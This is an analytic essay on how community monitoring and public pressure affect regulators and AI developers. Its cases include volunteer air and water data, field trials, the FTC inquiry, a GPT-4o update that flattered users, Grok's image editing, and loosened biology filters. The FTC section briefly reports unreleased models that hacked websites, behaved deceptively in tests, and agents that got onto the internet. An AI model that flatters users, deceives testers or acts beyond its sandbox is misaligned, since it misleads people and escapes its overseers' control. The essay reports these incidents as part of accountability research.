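The people who run monitoring programmes weren't optimistic either. In Kristine Stepenuck and Kenneth Genskow's survey of 345 coordinators of volunteer water monitoring in the United States, only 31% thought officials were receptive to using their data to manage natural resources, and 21% thought so for policy decisions. Researchers have paid little attention to the use of such data in policy. Of the 131 studies in a 2025 review of air monitoring by the public, 10% addressed it.

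These figures don't mean that regulators turned down nearly everything volunteers offered. Many projects exist to teach people about their local river and never ask an agency for anything. Officials may also follow up a volunteer's tip with their own measurements and record only those. But some groups did set out to change a decision, with very different results.

Air Alliance Houston, a nonprofit, bought monitors for about $4,000 each and sampled the air at five sites in Galena Park, a low-income area with one official monitor nearby. Experts at Rice University helped design the study, and a certified laboratory analysed the samples. Fine-particle pollution often exceeded the national standard. In 2014, when the EPA was about to declare that Houston met the standard, the group submitted its data and asked for more monitoring. The EPA replied that the monitors were not of an approved type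 and that the sampling didn't cover the three years it normally requires. It declared Houston compliant without taking more measurements.

In Philadelphia, volunteers from the Senior Environmental Corps found high levels of *E. coli* in a creek, a sign that raw sewage was getting in. They told the city's water authority, which then spent about a million dollars repairing leaking pipes.

The Philadelphia volunteers had two advantages over the Houston group, though they weren't obviously better scientists. The state regularly approved their organisation's quality plan, so nobody had to argue about the method after the result came in. They were also asking a utility to look at its own pipes, while the Houston group was challenging the official status of a whole region. Even so, the EPA could have agreed to the fairly modest request for further monitoring.

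### When an agency has to consider outside data

Part of the difference is legal. Under the EPA's rules for the Clean Water Act, each state must evaluate "all existing and readily available" data, including data from the public, when it lists its polluted waters. If a state decides not to use some of the data, it must explain why in writing.

The Clean Air Act has no matching duty. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that, when deciding which areas met air standards, the EPA could disregard private monitoring data it had been unable to verify. A separate EPA rule allows the agency to use any credible evidence in enforcement. So the EPA may use a volunteer's air data against a polluter, but it doesn't have to.

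A state that must deal with volunteers' data has a reason to help them produce data it can use. Virginia runs a support programme for volunteers, who supplied more than 20% of the data in its 2016 water quality report. One Virginia group, the Friends of the Shenandoah River, has its own accredited laboratory and 80 volunteers who sample at 150 sites. The EPA's Chesapeake Bay Program certifies groups at different levels, and data from groups at the highest level can go into official reports.

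The law is probably only part of the explanation. Volunteers were sampling water long before they had affordable air monitors, so officials have had time to get used to the practice. States also have far more water than they can test themselves.

An authority that has to consider outside data can still reject it. In Wyoming, the Western Watersheds Project sampled streams where cattle graze. The state at first refused the group's data, then used a later batch to declare three streams polluted. In 2014 it reversed that decision because the group had used a homemade sampling device, but it kept using the data to plan its own monitoring.

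Volunteers' data can be useful to an official as a lead even when it isn't good enough as proof. In Fairbanks, Alaska, the local government's monitor showed particle pollution so high that the EPA doubted the readings. A volunteer group placed one of its own cheaper devices beside an official monitor to show that the device worked in Arctic conditions, and then showed that the high readings were accurate. The EPA agreed to consider future readings from the local government's monitor, which was a better instrument than the volunteers' own, so the group didn't need the agency to use its data as official evidence.

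### Laws against community data

Louisiana, by contrast, has restricted how community air monitoring data can be used. In 2022 several community groups there won EPA grants to monitor air pollution, and companies feared the results might be used against them, according to the Environmental Law Institute's *Louisiana's Law Targets Community Air Monitoring* (2024). Industry groups helped draft a law that the state passed in 2024. Anyone who collects data to allege a breach of clean air law must now use federally approved methods. The state can't use data from other devices in enforcement, and residents can't use it in lawsuits against polluters.

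According to *Preserving Community Science in the Face of Attacks* (Minovi, 2026), popular low-cost sensors sell for a few hundred dollars, while approved equipment costs tens to hundreds of thousands. Kentucky passed a similar limit on enforcement in 2025, but comparable proposals failed in West Virginia and Ohio.

The law's supporters say they only want decisions to rest on the best data. Accuracy is a fair concern, because cheap sensors are usually less precise and a false accusation can be expensive for a company. But courts can already exclude unreliable evidence. According to the Environmental Law Institute, supporters gave no examples of groups misusing their data, and the EPA warned that the bill appeared to violate the agency's rule on credible evidence. The institute also thinks the law may be broad enough to stop the state from treating community data as a reason to investigate.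 That would be hard to justify by a concern for accuracy, since the state investigates to get better data.

Official monitoring doesn't make up for what the law discourages. *Louisiana communities are left in the dark on toxic air* (Alexander, 2026) reports an analysis by the news organisation Floodlight, which found that ten of the state's 25 largest industrial air polluters had no public monitor within five miles. The state didn't measure the three chemicals that researchers blame for most of the cancer risk in the area. When a refinery began leaking a flammable liquid in August 2023, more than six hours passed before the state started monitoring the air.

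It is less clear how far the law restricts what people may say. Minovi, who works for an advocacy group that opposes such laws, writes that groups face penalties of $30,000 to $1 million a day for publicly discussing their use of low-cost monitors. The Environmental Law Institute thinks groups can probably publish readings for general information, but that the restrictions could cover a public statement accusing a company of a violation. A small group may not want to go to court to find out which interpretation is right. Kimbrelle Kyereh, who lives beside chemical storage tanks in St. Rose, stopped taking air samples after the law passed. "I shut my mouth like they wanted me to," she told Alexander.

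Louisiana groups have sued the state, claiming that the law violates their right to free speech. They had filed the suit by January 2026, but in July Alexander still described the restrictions as an obstacle for residents. The groups have a helpful precedent from Wyoming, where the legislature responded to the stream sampling with special penalties for people who trespassed to collect environmental data. In 2017 a federal appeals court ruled that the constitution's free speech protection covers collecting such data, and a lower court later struck down a key part of the Wyoming law. This precedent doesn't settle the Louisiana case, because a state may have more freedom to decide what evidence its own officials use than to punish people for gathering it.

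AI companies could make a similar argument about accuracy and say that regulators should rely only on accredited laboratories with approved access. Such a rule would exclude most volunteers. If developers controlled the access, they would also have a say in who could produce evidence against them.

### Field trials of community monitoring

Case studies can't show what would have happened without the volunteers. Philadelphia might have found its leaking pipes anyway. Several research teams have therefore randomly chosen which places get community monitoring.

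Benjamin Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) compared official audits with public participation in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Olken told a randomly chosen group of villages in advance that government auditors would definitely inspect their project, when the usual chance was about 4%. Separately, in some villages, his team sent out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the spending, sometimes with anonymous comment forms.

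Engineers estimated how much money had gone missing by digging samples out of the finished roads, working out what each road should have cost, and comparing that with what officials said they had spent. The gap was about 28% without a guaranteed audit and about 19% with one. But officials in audited villages gave more of the project's jobs to relatives.

The invitations brought more people to the meetings, but on average participation did little to reduce the amount of money that went missing. Villagers reduced the theft of wages, which workers had an obvious reason to complain about. They had almost no effect on theft through materials, which made up most of the cost. The comment forms helped only when schools handed them out, which kept village leaders from choosing who got one.

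A trial in Uganda seemed to show that the public could achieve much more. In *Power to the People* (2009), Martina Björkman and Jakob Svensson randomly chose half of 50 rural clinics for a community monitoring programme. Local organisations gave residents and staff a report card on their clinic, and the two groups then met to agree on improvements and how residents would track them. A year later, the death rate among children under five was 33% lower around these clinics than around the others, and about 20% more patients were using them. The programme gave residents no power to punish staff.

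Pia Raffler, Daniel Posner and Doug Parkerson later tested a programme closely modelled on the earlier one at 376 Ugandan health centres, and followed more than 14,000 households. In *The Weakness of Bottom-Up Accountability* (2019), they reported a modest improvement in the quality of treatment and in patients' satisfaction. They found no effect on child mortality or on how many people used the centres, and no evidence that monitoring by residents had caused the improvement in treatment.

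The larger, second trial deserves more weight. The first had only 25 clinics in each group, so a few unusual ones can make a big difference, especially to an outcome as rare as a child's death. But the second trial doesn't prove that the first result was a fluke, because child mortality in Uganda had fallen a lot in the meantime and there was less room for improvement.

Trials on natural resources gave more consistent results. *Adoption of Community Monitoring Improves Common Pool Resource Management across Contexts* (2021), by Tara Slough, Daniel Rubenson and colleagues, combined six trials of community monitoring of forests and water in Brazil, China, Costa Rica, Liberia, Peru and Uganda. The trials introduced monitoring in 400 communities and compared them with another 347. Most of the 400 took up regular monitoring within the year. On average, people in these communities used less of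 the resource, knew more about it and were more satisfied with how the community managed it, but all of these effects were modest.

In the Peruvian trial, Indigenous communities in the Amazon received satellite alerts about possible deforestation, and paid residents went to check them. Slough and two co-authors estimated in a separate paper that the programme cut forest loss by about half in the first year and by about a fifth in the second. Based on what the patrols found, community assemblies could decide to confront the people cutting down trees or to call the authorities.

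### Public pressure and official power

Jonathan Fox offered an explanation for such mixed results in *Social Accountability* (2015), a review of earlier evaluations. He distinguished tactical programmes from strategic ones. A tactical programme gives people information, or a meeting to attend, in the hope that their complaints will be enough. A strategic programme also helps people organise over a longer period, and combines this with reforms that make officials able and willing to respond. He called this combination "voice" plus "teeth", where teeth include rewards for good performance as well as punishments.

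This fits much of the evidence. The Indonesian villagers mostly had voice, while the auditors came from a government agency that could get officials into trouble. The auditors also presented their findings at open village meetings, so officials faced their neighbours as well as the state. The Ugandan residents could ask for better treatment but couldn't discipline anyone. In Peru, the people monitoring the forest also had some power over it.

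However, Fox was reinterpreting existing studies, and once a programme is known to have succeeded, it is easy to conclude that it must have had enforcement power behind it. The theory also doesn't explain the large effect in the first Ugandan trial. Whether people can see the problem seems to matter too. The Indonesian villagers could tell when they hadn't been paid, but not when a road contained too little gravel.

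*Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Mark Buntaine, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in China that more directly tested a combination of public pressure and official power. When factories broke pollution limits, volunteers complained about a randomly chosen share of them, either privately or by tagging the regulator on Weibo, a social network. Public complaints to the regulator reduced later violations by roughly 60%, and private ones had a smaller effect. Regulators worked harder on a complaint when the researchers had added likes and shares to it.

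The volunteers in China used violations already recorded in official emissions data. They succeeded by making inaction embarrassing for a regulator that had the power to act. This suggests that an AI group could spend some of its effort on faults already on record, identifying the official responsible for acting on each one and publicly asking that official to do so. However, Chinese regulators answer to superiors who worry about public anger, and other regulators may find a Weibo-style campaign easier to ignore.

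Ordinary AI users are in a similar position to the villagers, since they see a chatbot's answers but not what happens inside the company. Finding internal failures requires something closer to Olken's auditors, with the authority to inspect the company.

### Who can act against an AI developer

Several public bodies have real power over frontier developers, but most of them can choose whether to respond to evidence from the public.

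| Authority | What it can do | Does it have to respond to the public's evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| California Attorney General | Investigate, issue subpoenas and sue, including under SB 53 | No |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Receive and review incident reports | No |
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Demand documents and testimony, and sue over unfair or deceptive practices | No |
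| European Commission's AI Office | Demand information, test general-purpose models and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | It has no general duty to answer ordinary users |
| EU data protection authorities | Investigate, order changes and fine companies up to 4% of worldwide revenue or €20 million, whichever is higher | Yes, if someone complains about the use of their own personal data |

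Data protection authorities have the strongest duty to answer. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an authority must look into a person's complaint as far as is appropriate and report back. If it doesn't deal with the complaint, or doesn't report on its progress or outcome within three months, the person can take the authority to court. A nonprofit can bring the complaint on the person's behalf. For example, noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, has filed complaints about ChatGPT generating false information about real people.

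That right covers only a small part of what volunteers find. It lets someone whom a chatbot falsely calls a murderer complain about the use of their personal data, but it usually doesn't cover a tester who gets weapon instructions from the same chatbot, even though that fault could hurt many more people.

Legislators could give AI regulators a duty like the one in the Clean Water Act. A regulator would publish a standard for outside evidence, evaluate all evidence that met it, and explain in writing, within a fixed time, any decision not to use that evidence. Without a standard, machine-written reports could overwhelm a small office. As a compromise based on the Chesapeake certification levels, the regulator could formally answer evidence with a complete, reproducible record and keep weaker reports on file to look for patterns.

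AI regulators would also have an advantage over the EPA, because they can often rerun a saved prompt, while no official can go back and measure the air on a past day. The regulator's own results could then serve as proof, and volunteers would only have to supply the lead. Groups could make this easier by following the example of the volunteers in Fairbanks. Before reporting a fault, they could run their method on a model that a government institute has already tested and show that they get similar results.

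It also helps to know what an official needs to prove. A finding that a model gave bad advice may be irrelevant to a consumer protection case unless the company had told customers that its product was safe. The group should therefore save the company's advertising and safety claims from the date of the tests and send them with the results.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The FTC opened an investigation of AI companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Two weeks later, it sent Anthropic and OpenAI document demands of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the agency wanted material on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies.

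*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives at the end of October. The FTC told Curi that people at other AI companies had received such demands too. No volunteer group could get this kind of evidence. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how its models are designed.

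There is no public evidence that an outside complaint started the inquiry. Curi connects it to incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively or aggressively in tests. The Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) also notes that companies had recently disclosed that their agents had gotten onto the internet and hacked external sites. Neither of Curi's reports mentions a user or watchdog complaint, but the FTC doesn't normally reveal what led it to investigate, so a complaint could still have contributed.

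An earlier case shows how hard it is to tell whether a complaint led an agency to act. In March 2023 the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a nonprofit, filed a complaint asking the FTC to investigate OpenAI. That July, news broke that the FTC was doing so. The timing suggests the complaint may have contributed, but ChatGPT was already getting so much attention that the agency might have acted anyway.

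Outside evidence could still influence the current inquiry. Curi reported that the FTC planned to send demands to third-party AI organisations. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) reports that CBS had named METR as one of the groups the agency planned to ask for information. This suggests that the agency wants to hear from someone other than the companies. But METR is a professional evaluator with privileged access, so we can infer little from this about the prospects of ordinary volunteers.

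The FTC's powers have limits too. It usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It can get an order requiring the company to change its conduct, then seek penalties if the company breaks the order. The law is also about harm to consumers and misleading claims, so a developer that took a serious risk inside its own laboratory, and was honest about it, might not have broken the law.

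Volunteers may have more to contribute to state cases about chatbots. The same day the FTC sent its demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. Saved conversations could be relevant evidence in such a case, and a group that has them would do better to approach the states now than to wait to be asked. Walter Lippmann thought public pressure works best when it strengthens officials who are already enforcing a rule. That is good tactical advice here, even for people who find his view too pessimistic.

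### Going to court without an agency

Sometimes the law lets the public bypass a reluctant regulator. Many American environmental laws allow citizen suits, in which a private group sues a polluter directly. Unlike an official, who can ignore a tip, a judge has to rule on a properly filed case.

Even the threat of a lawsuit can get a company to act. The Potomac Riverkeeper, a conservation group, sampled the river near a power company's coal ash pond in Virginia, found high levels of toxic metals, and formally warned the company that it intended to sue. The company negotiated new controls, and the state, which had also received the data, added requirements to the plant's permit. The group's first results only had to make the threat credible, because it expected to need more detailed sampling if the case went to court.

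At least one frontier developer is already facing a citizen suit. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, alleges that xAI unlawfully installed and ran dozens of polluting gas turbines to power its Colossus 2 data centre. Law360's *XAI Fails To Dodge Miss. NAACP Pollution Suit* reports that a federal judge in Mississippi denied the company's request to dismiss the case. The Trump administration also tried and failed to get the suit dismissed, according to Planetizen's *Trump does not have free reign to dismiss Clean Air Act violations* (2026). The judge hasn't yet decided whether xAI broke the law.

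If the NAACP wins, the court could make a frontier developer change how it powers its computers, even though the federal government opposed the case. But the suit depends on the public's right to sue under the Clean Air Act, and it concerns the turbines, not the models. SB 53 gives the public no similar right, so a group that catches a developer breaking its own safety framework can't sue under that law.

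## Getting a developer to change a decision

A group that can't sue or interest an official can still take its findings to the developer and the press. Developers have sometimes changed a decision within days, and sometimes ignored careful work by thousands of volunteers. When a company does change a decision, it is hard to tell whether it would have done so anyway. The most useful clues are what it was already planning, how quickly it acted, and what similar companies did when nobody had criticised them.

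### Naming companies in Gender Shades

The Gender Shades audit allows that last comparison. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that guessed people's gender from photographs. They used pictures of members of parliament, chosen to balance gender and skin tone. The software made most of its mistakes on darker-skinned women.

Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies their results privately in December 2017 and named them publicly in February 2018. IBM released a new version 66 days after the private notice, and the other two took about 190 days. In August 2018 researchers repeated the test and added two companies the first audit hadn't named. The table gives the gap in error rates between each product's worst and best groups, in percentage points.

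| Company | Named in the first audit? | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4 |

This is good but not conclusive evidence that naming companies works. Nobody had tested Kairos and Amazon in 2017, so they may have been improving too. The researchers also didn't pick them at random, but chose Amazon because it was promoting face recognition to the police and Kairos because it had publicly discussed the audit. Still, IBM and Microsoft both mentioned Gender Shades when they announced their updates, and Amazon's large gap suggests the market wasn't fixing the problem by itself.

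Naming several competitors at once probably helped, because none of them wanted to be the last to improve. The second test was just as important. IBM had reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women in its own version of the test, but it had counted only answers its software gave with at least 99% confidence. The outside test counted every answer, and the error rate was 17%.

The companies had fixed a narrow fault. A later US government study of 189 face recognition algorithms found that some falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. The larger decision, whether to sell the technology to police, changed only in June 2020, when IBM left the market and Microsoft and Amazon suspended police sales during nationwide protests for racial equality.

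### Twitter's crop and YouTube's buttons

In autumn 2020, Twitter users noticed that the site's automatic crop often seemed to keep a white face in a picture and cut out a Black one. Anyone could test this by posting a tall picture with a face at each end, and many people did.

Twitter ran a larger version of the same test, described in *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021). It found a 4% departure from equal treatment in favour of white people over Black people and an 8% departure in favour of women over men, both smaller than the most widely shared examples suggested. Twitter found no evidence for another complaint, that the crop focused on women's bodies, but *Auditing Saliency Cropping Algorithms* reports that this happened worryingly often in full-length photographs of women in front of logo-covered backdrops.

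Twitter began testing uncropped pictures in March 2021 and had given them to everyone by May. It might have done so eventually without the complaints, since users in the trial liked the larger pictures. But it had used the crop since 2018, and it looked for bias because of the complaints. The company also concluded that people should decide for themselves how to crop a picture, which went further than correcting the bias would have. The change outlasted the team that did the analysis, which Twitter laid off in November 2022, after Elon Musk bought the company.

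YouTube was much harder to persuade. Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets Findings* explains that the foundation behind the Firefox browser turned to volunteers after years of asking YouTube to be more open about its recommendations. The volunteers installed a browser extension that let them report videos they wished they hadn't watched. The extension had 37,380 installations, but according to Daily Dot's *Most videos people regretted watching on YouTube came from its recommendation algorithm*, the 3,362 reports came from 1,662 people, about 4% of those who installed it.

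Mozilla's second study, *Does This Button Work?*, was a stronger test. It used data shared by 22,722 volunteers to compare people whose requests to stop recommending something reached YouTube with a group whose requests did not. The Independent's *YouTube’s ‘dislike’ button has minimal impact on algorithm, researchers say* reports that the dislike button cut unwanted recommendations by 12%, "not interested" by 11%, and "Don't recommend channel", the most effective control, by only 43%.

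YouTube rejected the study. A spokesperson said it didn't consider "how our systems actually work", according to Bonggolto's *Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds*. TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want it to* adds that YouTube meant the controls to block a particular video or channel, not a whole topic. YouTube can reasonably object to counting every similar video as a failure, but a user who presses "not interested" presumably hopes for more than YouTube intended. Mozilla admitted that its volunteers weren't representative of YouTube's users, though this matters less when a study compares volunteers with each other. There is no sign that YouTube changed the controls as a result.

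### The flattering GPT-4o

The fastest safety-related reversal by a frontier developer was OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update that flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Late on Sunday it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

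Users, AI experts and former executives had all warned about the model's flattery, according to VentureBeat (2025). Their evidence was easy to understand, and many people could get similar answers from the model themselves. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the company's published rules for its models had a section against flattery. OpenAI could therefore hardly claim that it had intended this behavior.

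Users had also helped cause the problem. OpenAI had started using their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training, and these ratings can favour agreeable answers. In a small trial before the release, users seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the trial and released the new version. Of the two kinds of public feedback, only the complaints worked as a check.

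OpenAI was monitoring usage and feedback, so it would probably have noticed the flattery without a public outcry, but it might have taken much longer because it had no specific test for flattery before release and its other tests had looked good. It promised to add such a test and to let such problems block a launch even when other test results looked good. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also promised changes to training. The company's safety report on GPT-5 that August included results on flattery, so at least one of the changes outlasted the news coverage.

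### Cases in which officials stepped in

At the end of 2025, people on X began asking Grok, xAI's model, to undress women, and sometimes children, in photographs. Grok posted the results publicly, so victims, journalists and researchers could see them. On 9 January 2026, X restricted image generation on the site to paying users, which meant fewer people could make these images, but paying users still could. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom and California's Attorney General opened investigations. On 14 January, X said it would stop all users from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes.

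About two weeks of public exposure had produced little change, but the company imposed the broader restriction within days of official action. It seems unlikely to have gone as far without the officials. The fix was also incomplete, since Reuters reporters could still get Grok to produce sexualised images in February, even after telling it that the people shown hadn't consented.

In another case, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account months earlier, and its staff had reviewed and banned it, but the company didn't tell the police. Under pressure from the Canadian government, OpenAI then promised to change when it reports users, according to CIVICUS's *AI GOVERNANCE* (2026), an interview with the AI governance researcher Caio Machado. OpenAI now says it would report the same activity. It also faces 38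 lawsuits in a US federal court, including one from British Columbia.

This came to light only after people had died, a government had become involved and OpenAI's own account of events was available. Volunteers could not have found it by testing ChatGPT. Machado also warns that the promise is voluntary, so OpenAI could change the threshold again. The company says it made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026, but that number doesn't show how many threats it missed or how many harmless users it reported.

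### When users want fewer safeguards

Users don't always press for more safety. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users objected, including some who treated the old model as a friend. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring it back for paying customers. OpenAI had removed the model on purpose, so it would not have reversed the decision without the complaints. That spring, OpenAI had found GPT-4o too flattering after a faulty update, which the restored version did not include.

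OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, six months after users had persuaded it to bring the model back, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. In September 2025, OpenAI had also begun switching some sensitive conversations to a stricter model, and it kept doing so despite loud complaints.

A case from August 2026 is harder to judge. In June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model. Users complained that the safeguards blocked harmless questions and sometimes stopped their work midway. About two months later, Anthropic rewrote the rules its safety filters follow. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this cut the number of diverted questions by about 85%, though the filters still covered fields such as virology and toxicology.

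Anthropic had knowingly accepted many false alarms at launch, so it would probably have loosened the filters eventually anyway. Whether the change made the model less safe depends on which questions now get through. In an invented example, the filters diverted 1,000 questions a day before the change, 5 of them dangerous, and 150 a day after it. If those 150 still included all 5 dangerous questions, the stronger model would answer 850 more harmless questions a day with no loss of safety. If they included only 3, two dangerous questions a day would now reach the stronger model. Anthropic's own tests had found that Fable 5 could give a would-be bioweapon maker "significant uplift", so even a few dangerous questions could matter.

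User complaints will tend to favour fewer safeguards where the danger is rare and falls on other people. Users who benefit from looser filters know that they do, and many of them pay for the product, while the people a biological attack would hurt can't tell in advance that they will be victims, so they have no reason to write to Anthropic about its filters. A testing group could correct for this by asking a company that loosens a filter to publish how many dangerous test questions the filter stopped before and after the change.

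### Which decisions public pressure reaches

Companies also reversed several purely commercial or political decisions in 2026. In June, Dent (2026) reported in *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* that Anthropic was dropping a policy that had quietly hampered people using Fable 5 to build competing models. The model had been out for two days. In October, OpenAI abandoned a plan to cut usage limits for some of its $200-a-month subscribers and doubled the limits instead (McNeal, 2026, *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits*).

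On 5 November OpenAI promised to limit its use of confidentiality agreements with local officials and to pay the energy costs of future data centres that it owns and operates. Voters had backed restrictions on data centres two days earlier, according to *OpenAI Is Changing Its Tune on Data Centers Following Electoral Wipeout* (Gil, 2026). Two days is very little time to write a national policy, so OpenAI was probably already preparing it. It may have expected the result, in which case the prospect of the vote influenced the policy.

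The table compares the main cases, including the Midas Project's allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex.

| Case | Who raised it, and the evidence | Time to first change | Main pressure | What changed | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face analysis, 2018 | Two researchers, with error rates by group | 66 to 190 days | Reputation and competitors | Smaller gaps in accuracy | An outside retest confirmed it |
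| Twitter's crop, 2020–21 | Users, with repeatable photo tests | About 5 months | Reputation | Uncropped pictures | Yes, but the team didn't |
| YouTube's controls, 2022 | 22,722 volunteers, with an experiment | None | Reputation | Nothing known | |
| Flattering GPT-4o, 2025 | Users and experts, with conversations | About 3 days | Reputation and customers | Withdrawal and a new pre-release test | Yes, at least for the next major model |
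| Removal of GPT-4o, 2025 | Users, with complaints | About 1 day | Customers | OpenAI restored the model | Six months |
| Grok's image editing, 2026 | Victims, journalists and researchers, with public images | About 2 weeks | Regulators and national blocks | Limits on editing real people | Only partly effective |
| GPT-5.3-Codex safeguards, 2026 | A watchdog, with company documents | None | Reputation and possible legal action | Nothing known | |
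| Police referrals, 2026 | Officials and victims' families, with company records | Weeks after the shooting | Government and courts | A lower reporting threshold | Too early to tell |
| Fable 5's biology filters, 2026 | Users, with harmless questions the filters blocked | About 2 months | Customers | About 85% fewer diversions | Too early to tell |
| OpenAI's data centres, 2026 | Residents and voters, with local costs | 2 days after the vote | Voters | Promises on costs and secrecy | Too early to tell |

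Most of the successes concern something users could see. None shows a developer cancelling a training run, restricting its own use of a model or delaying a more capable model because of what the public had found. The case of the flattering GPT-4o comes closest, because OpenAI changed what it tests before a release and said it would change its training too, but it was still repairing a product it had already released.

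In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading developer announced a pause. The next month Altman said that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, which shows how easily a company's existing plans can be mistaken for a concession.

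These cases can't show how often public pressure works, because I chose them partly for being well known, and successes tend to be better known than failures. Outsiders are also more likely to hear about a change to a chatbot than about a change to a training run.

Visibility may not be the main reason for the pattern either. Everyone can see YouTube's recommendations, but changing them could affect how long people watch, and YouTube didn't change them. OpenAI changed its threshold for police referrals after a government pressed it, even though the public can't see those referrals. The developer's potential losses explain these two cases better than visibility does. A developer loses little by restoring an old model or dropping an unpopular limit, and can easily undo either change, while delaying a stronger model could lose it customers and its lead over competitors. Training and release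 decisions are usually hidden, and changing them usually puts more at risk for the developer, so the cases can't fully separate the two explanations.

If the burden on the developer matters this much, a group should look for the least burdensome change that would make a real difference. Asking a developer to add one published test before its next release, like the one OpenAI added for flattery, is more promising than asking it to cancel the release. The test may later give someone with more power a reason to delay a model.

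### What insiders achieved

Insiders can speak about decisions that users never see. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who worked on the early stages of training at Anthropic and previously at OpenAI, resigned over what he considered irresponsible development (Associated Press, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). He wrote that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that his first post had 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's similar warning on leaving OpenAI in 2024.

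Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity by leaving (Mills, 2026, in *Scoop*), which made his warning more credible, though he had been there only a few months and didn't work on safety. His colleagues' statements probably mattered more. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. That is a personal estimate, but a company can't easily dismiss it as an outsider's misunderstanding.

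Four days after the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to make their models more capable at a slower pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that two things had convinced him. The first was how fast AI had advanced since the summer. The second, according to paddo, was the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei also announced permanent access for outside evaluators (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). He told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

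Coxon's resignation probably affected the timing of Anthropic's promise and made it harder for the company to retreat. It is unlikely to be the only cause, because four days is a short time to arrange permanent access to a company, and Anthropic had been calling for binding audits of frontier models before he resigned, as The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports. Altman made a similar promise about evaluators that month, which suggests that the pressure had spread beyond one company. In October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also left and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls.

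Outside evaluators got more access that autumn, and no volunteer campaign has won anything comparable. But Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on making models more capable might be necessary, while Amodei wrote that pacing didn't mean halting training. paddo concludes that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since, so that is fair about training, but it is too harsh given the access evaluators gained.

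In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for legislation and described what Anthropic was already doing voluntarily. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the principles include employee-like access for evaluators and a speed limit meant to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Laws based on these principles would affect the decisions that public complaints haven't.

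Until then, outsiders can treat the call to slow down as a promise and check whether it is kept. The first evidence, METR's estimate for October, showed Anthropic's progress speeding up. That isn't encouraging, but one month was too short for a fair test. METR could repeat the estimate in spring 2027, and a watchdog could ask Anthropic now what result would count as slowing down.

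## Keeping the effort independent of the companies it watches

Outside evaluators can check whether Anthropic is slowing down only as long as Anthropic lets them in. Volunteers who rely on a developer's money, data or goodwill have the same problem. A company co-opts a public effort when it comes to steer, fund or use that effort so that the effort no longer constrains the company. This can happen through a series of reasonable compromises, without bad faith on either side.

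### How control passes to the company

The most obvious way developers could influence the effort is through money. Arena sells evaluations to the developers it ranks, and frontier developers have paid for prizes in Gray Swan's contests. This doesn't show that any particular result is wrong, but an organiser who depends on one developer for half the budget has to consider whether publishing something that developer will hate would put next year's salaries at risk.

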